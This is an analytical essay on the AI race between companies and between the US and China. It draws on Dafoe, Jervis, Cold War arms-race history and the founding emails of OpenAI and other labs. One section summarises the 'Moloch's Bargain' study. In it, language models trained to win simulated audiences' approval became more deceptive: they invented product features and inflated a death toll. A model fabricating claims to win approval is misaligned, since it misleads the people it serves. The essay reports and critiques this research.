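Technological determinism is the common idea that technology advances by itself and society has to adapt. Most historians of technology distrust it, because when they study an invention closely they find people who argued about it and could have decided differently. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, argued in *On Technological Determinism* (2015) that each view can be right under particular conditions, and that the most important condition is the scale at which one looks.

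People's values and quarrels do a lot to shape a technology within one company or one decade, but over centuries, military and economic competition among many rival states narrows the possibilities. A state that rejects a powerful technology becomes poorer and weaker than its neighbours, which may then conquer it, dominate its trade or frighten it into copying them. Dafoe called this theory military-economic adaptationism. It applies only when competition is serious and the technology does confer wealth or power.

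Japan's history illustrates how a society can decline a technology for generations, but only until a stronger rival arrives. From the seventeenth century, its rulers restricted gun-making and kept most foreigners out. This did them little harm for two hundred years because no strong rival was close enough to take advantage. In 1853 American warships arrived and demanded access to Japanese ports. Fifteen years later the regime had fallen, and its successor began building a modern army and modern industry.

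Dafoe's theory gives a reason to expect that, if AI brings great military and economic power, most surviving states will eventually use it. It is much less useful for predicting whether a particular system arrives in 2027 or 2035, and people who want to slow the race are mostly arguing about that kind of timing. Over a period of several years, a few governments and companies still have choices to make.

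### Breeding better salesmen

In *Moloch's Bargain* (2025), the Stanford researchers El and Zou ran a small selection process on language models and measured how the models' honesty changed. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?* traces the name to Alexander through the paper's bibliography.

They used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, in three simulated markets. The models wrote sales pitches from real product descriptions, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. The model wrote two versions of each text. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different personalities, commented on both and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model to write more like the version the majority had picked. In one variant, which usually worked better, the model also learned to predict the comments.

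The instructions told the models to stay truthful. El and Zou then used another model, GPT-4o, to check the messages for false or misleading claims. The results for the variant with comments were as follows.

| Market | Model | Contests won against its untrained version | Messages flagged before training | Messages flagged after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
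| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

One trained model described a watch case as soft, flexible silicone, although the product description did not mention silicone. Another raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80. El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric and encouragement of unsafe behaviour. Bad behaviour rose in nine of the ten combinations of model and measure.

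The paper's headline figures make the effect sound larger than it is. The reported 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 1.7% to 4.8% in the share of Qwen's social media posts that were false. Qwen also made about four more misleading sales pitches out of 1,024, with almost no gain in sales. The abstract pairs the sales gain from one training method with the rise in deception from the other.

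The gains in persuasion also appeared with real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925 comparisons run by El and Zou. But the effect on honesty depended on the audience. When simulated people were described only by traits such as age, sex and income, instead of a biography, the trained models won by even more on average. Misleading sales pitches and populism increased again, but election disinformation on average did not, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. So competition for approval increased deception only where the audience happened to prefer the deceptive version.

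The simulated customers also had no way to return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real people can check facts and punish fabrication. They compared trained models only with untrained ones, not with models trained on randomly picked versions, so some of the increase may come from the training itself. The experiment is good evidence that a process that rewards only winning can produce dishonesty nobody wanted. But no seller in it went out of business, so it provides no evidence about whether honest companies survive.

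### Six companies are not a population

In a reply to Alexander, the blogger Nintil argues that Alexander mixes several kinds of problem together and assumes that everyone is completely selfish. Nintil thinks that if people are only 95% selfish, they can escape many of the traps. For example, someone in the electric-shock country can tell their family that the system is mad. The family will not kill them and will tell their friends, and after a while nobody enforces the rules.

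Nintil's more important objection is that real competition is usually less fierce than perfect competition, the condition under which Alexander's argument works best. Under perfect competition, many firms sell the same thing and none can afford any extra cost. Real companies usually have some slack, and they answer to workers, courts and customers with values of their own. In *Moloch Hasn't Won*, Zvi similarly thinks that people who despair are tacitly assuming perfect competition. He points out that coffee is not routinely poisoned and that few employers pay only the minimum wage.

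Rivals can also stop competing by merging. Nintil quotes an account of PayPal's early days, when many of its staff worked 100-hour weeks to beat Elon Musk's company X.com. In early 2000 both companies came to fear a financial crash more than they feared each other, and they merged on equal terms. A merger ends the race between two companies, but it also removes a competitor, which may leave customers worse off.

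Some of Nintil's evidence is out of date. World military spending rose every year from 2015 to 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, whereas the post cites falling American military spending and shrinking nuclear stockpiles as signs that arms races are fading. Nintil also argues that human competition is less harsh than evolution because people can look ahead, but Bostrom's careful competitors give up early because they look ahead.

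The amount of selection in the AI industry depends on three things. Companies must differ in how careful they are, because if all are equally careless there is nothing to select. The process must have enough time. And companies that hold back must actually lose money, staff or influence.

The leading AI companies differ in how careful they are, but there are only about six of them, so one failed model or one brilliant hire could easily matter more than those differences. Among thousands of coffee growers, by contrast, luck averages out and a small difference in costs decides who survives.

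Replacement could take less time than the table suggests, because AI companies grow so fast. If careful companies doubled in size every year and careless ones tripled, the careful companies' share would fall from one half to a tenth in less than six years, instead of 47. But growth rates like these seldom last, and nobody has shown that carelessness makes an AI company grow faster. It could even slow growth, since business customers may prefer a supplier whose agents don't break into other people's systems.

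The penalty for restraint also varies by company. Google, Meta and Microsoft make most of their money from other products and could trail in AI for years without going out of business. OpenAI and Anthropic depend more on investors, who can stop funding them. Anthropic complicates the argument that competition replaces companies that hold back, because its founders set out to be more careful than others and it is now one of the two leaders. Either caution is less of a disadvantage than the argument assumes, or Anthropic became a leader by giving up some of its caution, as its critics believe.

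### Five days in November

Selection can also act on chief executives. If one who slows down is soon replaced by someone who won't, then what any chief executive wants hardly matters. Events at OpenAI in November 2023 were close to a test of this.

OpenAI should have been better able than other companies to resist commercial pressure, because it was controlled by a non-profit board whose duty was to humanity, not to investors. On Friday 17 November the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". By Sunday night it had hired Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, as interim chief executive. Two months earlier, Shear had written that if AI development was moving at a speed of 10, it should slow to 1 or 2.

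He had no time to try. On Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, announced that it was hiring Altman. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. The signers included Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days before. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return, with a mostly new board.

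Safety was part of the dispute between Altman and OpenAI's board, but nobody had ordered a slowdown, so the board's removal is not a clear example of competition replacing those who hold back. Shear said that the board had not dismissed Altman over any specific disagreement on safety. OpenAI's summary of an outside review, published in March 2024, attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and ruled out concerns about safety or the pace of development, though OpenAI had an interest in that finding. Helen Toner, one of the directors who lost their seats, later said that Altman had withheld information from the board and misinformed it about the company's safety processes. Altman had also objected to a paper she co-wrote that praised Anthropic for delaying the release of its chatbot.

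The employees had several reasons for wanting Altman back. Many liked him, and the board never properly explained its decision. They were also about to sell shares at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and the upheaval would probably have stopped the sale. The letter shows that staff with other jobs to go to can overrule the people legally in charge, but not whether they would have done the same for a chief executive they disliked, or against a board that had given good reasons.

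The evidence on whether leaders are replaceable is therefore mixed. Altman turned out to be very hard to replace, which counts against the idea that anyone could have filled his role. The company looked easier to replace, because if the employees had carried out their threat to move to Microsoft, much the same people would have built much the same models there, without a non-profit board above them. That would resemble what Andrew Critch calls a robust agent-agnostic process, which goes on much the same whoever carries it out. Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, wrote in *The Economist* in 2024 that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

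Selection also continued through who stayed. In May 2024 Sutskever and Jan Leike, who together had led OpenAI's work on controlling future AI systems, left the company. Leike complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Their departure made OpenAI's remaining staff less cautious on average without changing anyone's mind. Both stayed in the field. Leike went to Anthropic, and Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence, which said it would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. Within a year investors valued it at $32 billion. People who lose an argument inside one AI company can take their views and skills to another, or start a new one, which adds a competitor to the race.

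## Races driven by beliefs about the rival

Bostrom's careful competitors stop being careful before they have lost anything, because they expect to lose. Whether they are right depends on what their rivals are doing, which rivals tend to hide. Two competitors who would both rather slow down can end up racing because each has misjudged the other. Great powers have made such mistakes, with severe consequences, and people who benefited from the mistakes sometimes helped cause them.

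### Forts, tanks and submarines

A country that feels threatened buys tanks to guard its border. Its neighbour cannot know what the tanks are for, so it buys tanks too, and the first country now has more to fear. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. John Herz coined the term in 1950, but the best-known account is Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). Jervis argued that two things determine how bad the dilemma is.

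Jervis asked whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. Forts can't be used to invade, so a country can build them without alarming its neighbours, but tanks can both defend and attack. He also asked whether attack or defence has the advantage, which depends partly on whether it takes more or less than a dollar of defence to offset each dollar the enemy spends on forces that could attack.

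Suppose that all weapons can be used for both defence and attack, and one country has $100 million worth of them. If fifty cents' worth of weapons can offset a dollar's worth of the other side's, the neighbour feels safe with $50 million, and neither country needs to buy more. If it takes two dollars' worth, the neighbour needs $200 million, the first country then needs $400 million, and so on. Neither can ever feel safe, although both only want to be left alone.

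| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons look alike | Most dangerous, because every purchase alarms the neighbour | Some alarm, but both countries can feel safe |
| Defensive weapons look different | Peaceful countries can show that they are peaceful, but aggression may pay | Safest |

Governments act on their beliefs about these conditions, and those beliefs may be false. Before 1914 most European general staffs thought that attack had the advantage, so they planned to strike fast. Machine guns and trenches soon proved them wrong, but the war had already begun.

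Nuclear weapons reverse some of the usual labels of "offensive" and "defensive". Nobody can reliably shield a city from them, so a country's safety depends on being able to strike back. Jervis counted missiles on hidden submarines as defensive because they would survive an attack but were too inaccurate at the time to destroy the enemy's missiles. A shield over a country's cities counts as offensive because the country could then attack without fearing retaliation.

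Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, apply the security dilemma to AI. They point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. It is also hard to classify as offensive or defensive, since a model that finds flaws in a country's own software for engineers to fix can also find them in other countries' software.

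Analysts disagree about which side AI would favour. Some fear it could locate an enemy's submarines and so remove the enemy's ability to strike back. The political scientist James Fearon thinks countermeasures would stop even a superintelligence from doing this, and others expect spying to eliminate any lead. But if officials believe that whoever builds superintelligence first could dominate everyone else, they will act as if they were in the most dangerous corner of the table, whether or not they are.

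### How a false belief comes true

In 1948 Merton coined the term "self-fulfilling prophecy" for a false belief that leads people to act in a way that makes it true. His example was a sound bank that fails because its depositors hear it is about to fail and withdraw their money.

A race can start in a similar way. Two states in the earlier stag hunt, with risks of 60% and 70% and a penalty of 100 for losing, should each slow down only if at least 67% sure that the other will. State A thinks there is a 75% chance that State B is cautious, meaning that B will slow down if A does, and a 25% chance that B is determined to win, so A plans to slow down.

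Then B builds an enormous data centre. A state bent on winning would certainly build one, but a cautious state might too, say half the time, for its banks and hospitals. By Bayes' rule, the chance that B is bent on winning is now

0.25 × 1 / (0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.5) = 0.4

A is now only 60% sure that B will slow down, so it races. B is cautious, but once A is racing, B does better by racing too (a payoff of −70 rather than −100). A's officials then cite B's racing as proof that they were right. It isn't evidence for their view, because once A was racing, B would have raced whether or not it was cautious. A should still put the chance that B isn't cautious at 40%.

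A made no mistake until that last step. Seeing the data centre gave it good reason to be less confident, and its lower confidence gave it good reason to race. Both of Jervis's conditions mattered. A would have had no cause for alarm if it had been able to see what the data centre was for, and 60% confidence would have been enough for it not to race if losing had carried no penalty.

In this example, a general, lobbyist or spy who wants A to race only has to lower A's confidence from 75% to 66%, and does not have to convince A that B is an enemy.

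### The German bomb

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, found the first evidence that uranium atoms can split. Physicists who had fled Hitler knew how able their former colleagues were. In August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter, drafted with Leo Szilard's help, warning President Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized.

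Germany had a uranium programme, but early in 1942 its army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the war, and gave up control of the work. That June the physicist Werner Heisenberg briefed Albert Speer, the armaments minister, and the scientists surprised Speer by asking for so little money. The US Army put General Leslie Groves in charge of the Manhattan Project in September 1942, so most of the race to beat Germany took place after Germany had stopped trying to build a bomb for that war. The United States spent about $2 billion, and Germany about 8 million marks, or roughly $2 million.

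American investigators following the Allied armies reached Strasbourg in late November 1944 and found the papers of a leading German physicist. The papers convinced Samuel Goudsmit, the investigators' scientific head, that Germany had no bomb and was not close to building one. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, left the Manhattan Project's laboratory at Los Alamos the next month because the project had lost its original purpose. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project tested its first bomb on 16 July 1945, ten weeks after Germany surrendered. The United States bombed Hiroshima three weeks later.

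The refugees who warned of a German bomb believed the danger was real, and they were right to take it seriously given what they knew. They gained little from the warning. In July 1945 Szilard organised a petition against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms, but it probably never reached President Truman. By then the project had other reasons to continue. The war with Japan was still going on, the money had been spent, and Groves regarded Russia as the enemy. He testified in 1954 that he had come to this view within about two weeks of taking charge of the project.

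The effort to beat Germany also helped start a real race. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British journals had stopped publishing on fission. He wrote to Stalin, correctly, that this silence meant the two countries were working on a bomb. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

### The missile gap

The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) in August 1957 and launched Sputnik on a similar rocket that October. American intelligence agencies then had to estimate how many ICBMs the Soviet Union would soon have, with very little evidence.

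| When | Soviet ICBMs |
|---|---|
| Estimate of December 1957, for mid-1958 to mid-1959 | Up to 10 |
| Estimate of August 1958, for 1960 | 100 |
| Estimate of August 1958, for 1961 or 1962 | 500 |
| Estimate of February 1960, for mid-1961 | 140 to 200 |
| Estimate of September 1961, for that month | 10 to 25 |
| Ready for launch in 1961 | About 4 |

The 1958 figures estimated what Soviet factories could produce if the leadership gave missiles priority. In public debate, people easily mistook them for a forecast of what the factories would produce. American satellites began photographing Soviet territory in August 1960 and found hardly any launch sites, which discredited the estimate. By late 1961 the United States had dozens of ICBMs, so the gap was in its favour.

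Several parties stood to gain from the error. The Air Force, which would operate America's land-based missiles, made higher estimates than the Army and Navy. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been the first secretary of the Air Force, got some of his alarming figures from a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, which built the Atlas missile. John F. Kennedy used the gap against the Republicans in the Senate and in his 1960 presidential campaign. President Eisenhower doubted the gap existed, partly because of photographs from U-2 spy planes, but he could not publish them without admitting to the flights.

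The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, promoted the same error. He had few missiles but wanted the Americans to think he had many, so in November 1959 he boasted that a single factory had produced 250 rockets with hydrogen warheads in a year. His son Sergei later recalled asking how he could claim to be turning out missiles like sausages when the country had two or three. Khrushchev replied that what mattered was what the Americans believed. A state that exaggerates its strength to gain respect can therefore risk making its rival race against it.

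The Kennedy administration knew by the autumn of 1961 that there was no missile gap, but it still built 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then built ICBMs on a large scale and had more than the United States by about 1970. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the United States had built more than it needed because it could not be sure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one. The false belief of 1958 had helped to bring about something like the Soviet force that Americans had feared, though the humiliation of the Cuban missile crisis also gave Moscow a reason to build.

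### A ban that Moscow thought was a trick

President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in November 1969. In April 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and dozens of other countries signed a treaty that banned such weapons but included no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme, much of it inside Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian drug maker. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, estimated that about 60,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons at the peak. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed the deaths on bad meat.

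Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues never believed Nixon had meant it. They assumed the Americans were hiding their programme, as the Soviets were hiding theirs. He changed his mind only in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found nothing in use.

American agents may have planted some of that suspicion. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, reported in 2000 that American intelligence had used a double agent to persuade Moscow that the United States was continuing a secret biological weapons programme. No one has shown that this changed a Soviet decision, and the belief cannot have been the only cause of the Soviet programme, which dated from the 1920s. Some Soviet scientists also stood to gain from weapons work. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov won funding for genetics, which Stalin's government had crushed, by promising the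 leadership new weapons.

The American experience supports a very different lesson, because the United States stopped and its rival carried on in secret for two decades. Someone who believes China would cheat on an AI agreement could fairly cite this case. But stopping did the United States no obvious harm, because it could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons. A country that gave up a decisive lead in AI might be less safe.

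Historians remember these cases partly because the fears were false or exaggerated, so the cases cannot show how often such fears are right.

### Who told Washington about a race with China

American fears of losing an AI race to China date from 2017, when China's State Council published its AI development plan, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That year, Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep pace. One official later concluded that the claim about China was "just being used as a sales pitch".

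In their 2018 paper *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, the Cambridge researchers Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that calling AI development a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing, because it makes caution look like weakness, discourages cooperation and may start a real one. They also warned that developers in a real race would be tempted to skimp on safety, and that the winner might misuse its power.

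Companies soon began using the story to argue against regulation. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, says the industry used it against a federal data protection law, a package of antitrust reforms in 2022 and a bill on AI accountability. Transformer reports that it was also used against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required safety tests. According to a website paid for by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's proposals for Trump's AI Action Plan mention China more than 30 times, including as a reason to relax copyright.

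The story may still be true, since Convair would have had the same reason to sell missiles if the gap had been real. The companies also disagree about policy. Anthropic uses the rivalry to argue for tighter limits on selling chips to China, while Nvidia, which sells the chips, says that America wins by sharing its technology. The critics have ties of their own. Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for think tanks that helped shape the limits on chips.

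### What China is racing for

Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), concluding that the story of China racing to superintelligence in order to dominate the world is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues quote this passage and largely agree. They note that neither country has imposed the secrecy that surrounded the nuclear arms race.

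Chinese policy gives this view some support. The AI+ Initiative, the country's main AI strategy, focuses on spreading AI through industry and does not mention superintelligence. The five-year plan of March 2026 mentions general AI only to say that the country will explore its "development paths". Transformer also reports that Beijing has not gathered the country's computing power into one place, as a state-led sprint would probably require. Zhipu, a leading Chinese developer, has raised about $2 billion in all, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI.

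But China does compete. *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, cites a Stanford index that puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7%. It also quotes JPMorgan's view that two free-to-download models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, came close to the American frontier. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have said they want to build AGI. The scholar Di, in *China’s AI Strategy*, urges Beijing to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to get other countries to adopt Chinese AI. An Atlantic Council analyst says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that China's army wants AI to speed up its decisions in war.

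So there is strong evidence of a race over markets, models and military uses, but only weak evidence of a state-led sprint to superintelligence. Public documents cannot rule out a secret programme, as Biopreparat shows, and a company does not need a national plan to build something dangerous.

The distinction may also matter less than Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument suggests. If American companies stopped and Chinese companies merely continued at their usual pace, the Chinese companies would catch up in six to nine months, by Sacks's estimate. They might take longer if they depend on American models. American officials accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba of distillation, or training a model on a stronger one's answers, and a follower that learns this way slows down when the leader does. ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026) reports that Beijing calls distillation common practice.

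### Each side expects the other to keep going

In September 2026, Bessent said that the Chinese would not pause and that if they pulled ahead, "then nothing else matters", Axios reported. The first claim is a forecast, and nobody has tested it by offering China a pause that both sides could check. If the second is true, losing would be so bad that the United States would need to be almost certain that China would slow down too before doing so itself.

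China's official line is friendlier, but it does not offer to stop. Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*, called in July for international cooperation and for AI that is "always under human control". He also wanted AI to advance "with both speed and stability", and criticised countries that stretch the idea of national security, an apparent reference to American limits on chips. The day before the speech, 29 countries had agreed to set up an AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China’s Xi says no country should dominate AI* (2026).

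The dispute over Amodei's September essay on pacing illustrates the security dilemma in AI. He proposed slowing down, but also tightening limits on chips for China and cracking down on distillation. He thinks a longer lead gives democracies room to be careful. The Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*) and accused him of wanting to throttle China first and negotiate afterwards. The proposal fits both readings because anything that lengthens one side's lead puts the other further behind.

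Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, told Qi that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Bessent made the same claim about China.

The limits on chips may strengthen these beliefs, because each government can cite the other's conduct as a reason for its own. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* warns that the limits could hasten China's development of its own advanced chips, which Washington could not then withhold. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent said in November that China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it is still allowed to buy while it built its own, though he thought it was "probably many years behind". The limits are not the only cause of this effort, since China wanted its own chips long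 before they began.

In September the two governments also set up a regular dialogue on AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". His concern is close to Jervis's diagnosis. On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details. Four days earlier, his Commerce Department had tightened the limits on chips again.

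Bessent also said that the two presidents had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. Each government's officials must therefore rely largely on their own side's account of what the other promised.

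## The people, companies and governments that started the AI race and could stop it

The belief in a missile gap spread partly because some people gained from spreading it. Particular people also founded the companies in the AI race, and several of them wrote to each other about their reasons. Elon Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman and OpenAI has made many of those messages public, so anyone can compare the idea that nobody is behind the race with what the founders wrote.

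### "Someone other than Google"

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. They wanted to build general AI and use it to solve other problems, and they had few competitors because few researchers thought it possible. In 2011, Legg called AI his number one risk for the century. Google bought the company in 2014. According to Tom's Hardware, DeepMind's success was probably one of the main reasons OpenAI was founded.

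Musk had invested in DeepMind but distrusted Google, its new owner. He testified in 2026 that he once asked Google's co-founder Larry Page what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. By Musk's account of this private conversation, Page said that would be fine as long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for objecting. Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections* quotes Musk as saying that OpenAI exists because of that remark.

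Altman gave a different reason when he proposed the lab. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces his email to Musk of 25 May 2015, in which he wondered whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and concluded "almost definitely not". He thought that since it would happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google" to do it first. He suggested a Manhattan Project for AI and promised to support all regulation. A month later he proposed holding back a letter about regulation until the lab was running.

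The plan depended on Altman's view that nobody could stop AI, which neither he nor Musk questioned in the released emails. Musk says he raised his fears about AI with President Obama in 2015, according to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk also attended a meeting of DeepMind's ethics board that year, but the emails contain no plan to ask Google to slow down.

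The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes evidence that Musk and Altman meant to build AI more responsibly than Google and Facebook. Greg Brockman, another founder, hoped OpenAI would enter the field as a neutral group and turn the conversation towards humanity winning, "rather than any particular group or company". Less than three weeks later, on the day OpenAI launched, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make huge counteroffers to everyone who had joined. The next day OpenAI raised its founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000 and asked the team to promise to ignore other offers.

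OpenAI joined a bidding contest for researchers that was already under way, and made it more expensive. According to a list Brockman sent Musk in February 2016, Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year and Apple was offering people $550,000 in cash. Musk told Brockman to raise OpenAI's offers, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

Musk also wrote that month that it is "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors". He thought the chance of DeepMind building the kind of AI he feared would probably pass 10% within two or three years. DeepMind did not build such an AI in that time. Overestimating competitors may be prudent for one company, but if every company does it, they can all believe they are behind.

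### A charity that needed billions

OpenAI began as a non-profit so that it would not have to earn a return. In July 2017 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk and Brockman that to build safe AGI, OpenAI needed to have the best results in the field every year, go from 600 specialised chips to 5,000 as soon as possible, and secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage". Leading the field required far more money than the founders expected from donations.

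They agreed on a for-profit company but not on who would control it. In September, Brockman and Sutskever told Musk that his terms could give him absolute control over AGI. They shared his fear that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", and saw no sense in a structure that would let Musk create one. They also told Altman that they could not fully trust his judgement because they did not understand what he wanted. Musk cut off his funding within minutes. He left the board in February 2018, and that December he told the others that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

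To guard against a race, OpenAI promised in its April 2018 Charter that if a careful project with good values came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing and help that project. A typical trigger would be the project having a better-than-even chance of success within two years. But OpenAI would judge for itself whether a rival qualified, and a company in a race has an obvious reason to decide that no rival does.

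In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could pay its first investors up to 100 times what they put in. OpenAI's lawyer told jurors in 2026 that it needed the company to buy computing power and keep scientists whom DeepMind might otherwise hire, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it’s not OK to ‘loot a charity’*.

Microsoft also joined the race out of fear of Google. In a June 2019 email exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, admitted that he had dismissed the AI labs while they were competing at games. He became "very, very worried" when Microsoft took about six months to copy a language model that Google had already had for at least six months. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, replied that this was why he wanted the OpenAI deal. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI the following month, Quartz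 reports.

OpenAI's founders wanted to keep Google from winning, and Microsoft paid for their work because it was losing to Google. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google came under pressure from both companies. Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, and Nadella told The Verge that he wanted people to know Microsoft had made Google "dance". Two months after that interview, Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI lab to speed up their work.

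### Two more labs that meant to be safer

Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. Amodei calls Anthropic's plan to make other companies match its precautions a "race to the top". As part of this plan, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. He denies that the plan was ever to build safe AI before someone else built unsafe AI.

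In 2023 TechCrunch obtained a document in which Anthropic told investors that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. Investors who believed this had a good reason to fund faster development. Anthropic may have improved other companies' habits, as Amodei says, but it also became a rival to OpenAI and is now level with it.

In March 2023 Musk founded xAI and signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. He said that xAI would seek to understand the universe, and that an AI that cared about the truth would be safer than its rivals. According to Axios, he argued at the trial that the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that xAI is for-profit.

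Each of these founders could argue that if dangerous AI was coming anyway, the world would be better off with a more careful company in the lead. The argument may have been right in each individual case. But the existing labs stayed when a new one arrived, so each attempt to make the race safer added a competitor.

### Who gains from speed

Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI and has invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. It can profit whichever of them wins, as long as they all keep buying chips. A long slowdown would threaten those sales, even if everyone agreed it made AI safer.

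Investors' interests are more mixed. OpenAI was worth $852 billion in May 2026 and preparing to sell shares to the public, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Investors paying that price expect a great deal of growth. But Microsoft now owns shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and gains little when one spends heavily to take customers from the other. It might benefit from a truce, which is one reason competition authorities would examine one closely.

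Quartz reports that Amodei has called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, thinks Amodei is genuinely concerned but puts his ambitions first, since he is not worried enough to delay selling shares. Karpf also argues that all of Amodei's proposals for slowing down would benefit Anthropic. Outlook India found no evidence that Amodei timed his warnings to suit the share sale. Both may be right, because Amodei could sincerely favour rules that also benefit his company.

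The US government openly promotes speed. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, lists more than 90 measures. Federal agencies were to find and remove rules that hold AI back, speed up permits for data centres and power lines, and help American companies sell complete AI systems to allies. Officials also proposed keeping federal AI money away from states with burdensome AI laws, so a state that tried to slow the race could lose funding. The plan also includes precautions, such as research on understanding and controlling AI, and tests of frontier models for national security risks.

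It came more than two years after ChatGPT, so it can't have started the race among the companies. But it made leaving the race harder, because a company that slowed down would now be ignoring its government's stated aim as well as its investors. Still, people can want America to win without supporting a race at full speed. Senator Mark Warner said after a meeting with Nvidia's chief executive that America needs to win, but he rejected a race with "no guardrails at all", as quoted in thezvi's *AI #179 Part 2*.

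### Wanting to win and wanting a race

A runner who wants to win would be happy if everyone else went home, but the person selling tickets needs the race to take place.

Most of the people who started the AI labs would welcome their rivals quitting. If Google had given up AI the day after OpenAI launched, Altman and Musk would have been delighted. Under the Action Plan, it would presumably be a triumph if China dropped out. Nvidia has more to gain from competition, since it would lose customers if every developer but one gave up, but it wants sales and would be just as happy to get them without a race. Amodei's plan does need competitors, because somebody has to copy Anthropic's precautions, but it doesn't need them to go any faster.

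Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, may be the best example of someone who wanted a rival to join the AI race. In early 2023, answering questions with AI cost more than ordinary search, and Google had far more search revenue to lose, so forcing Google to respond was part of the appeal of adding AI to Bing. But he was aiming at Google's profits, and he had no control over what Anthropic or China did next.

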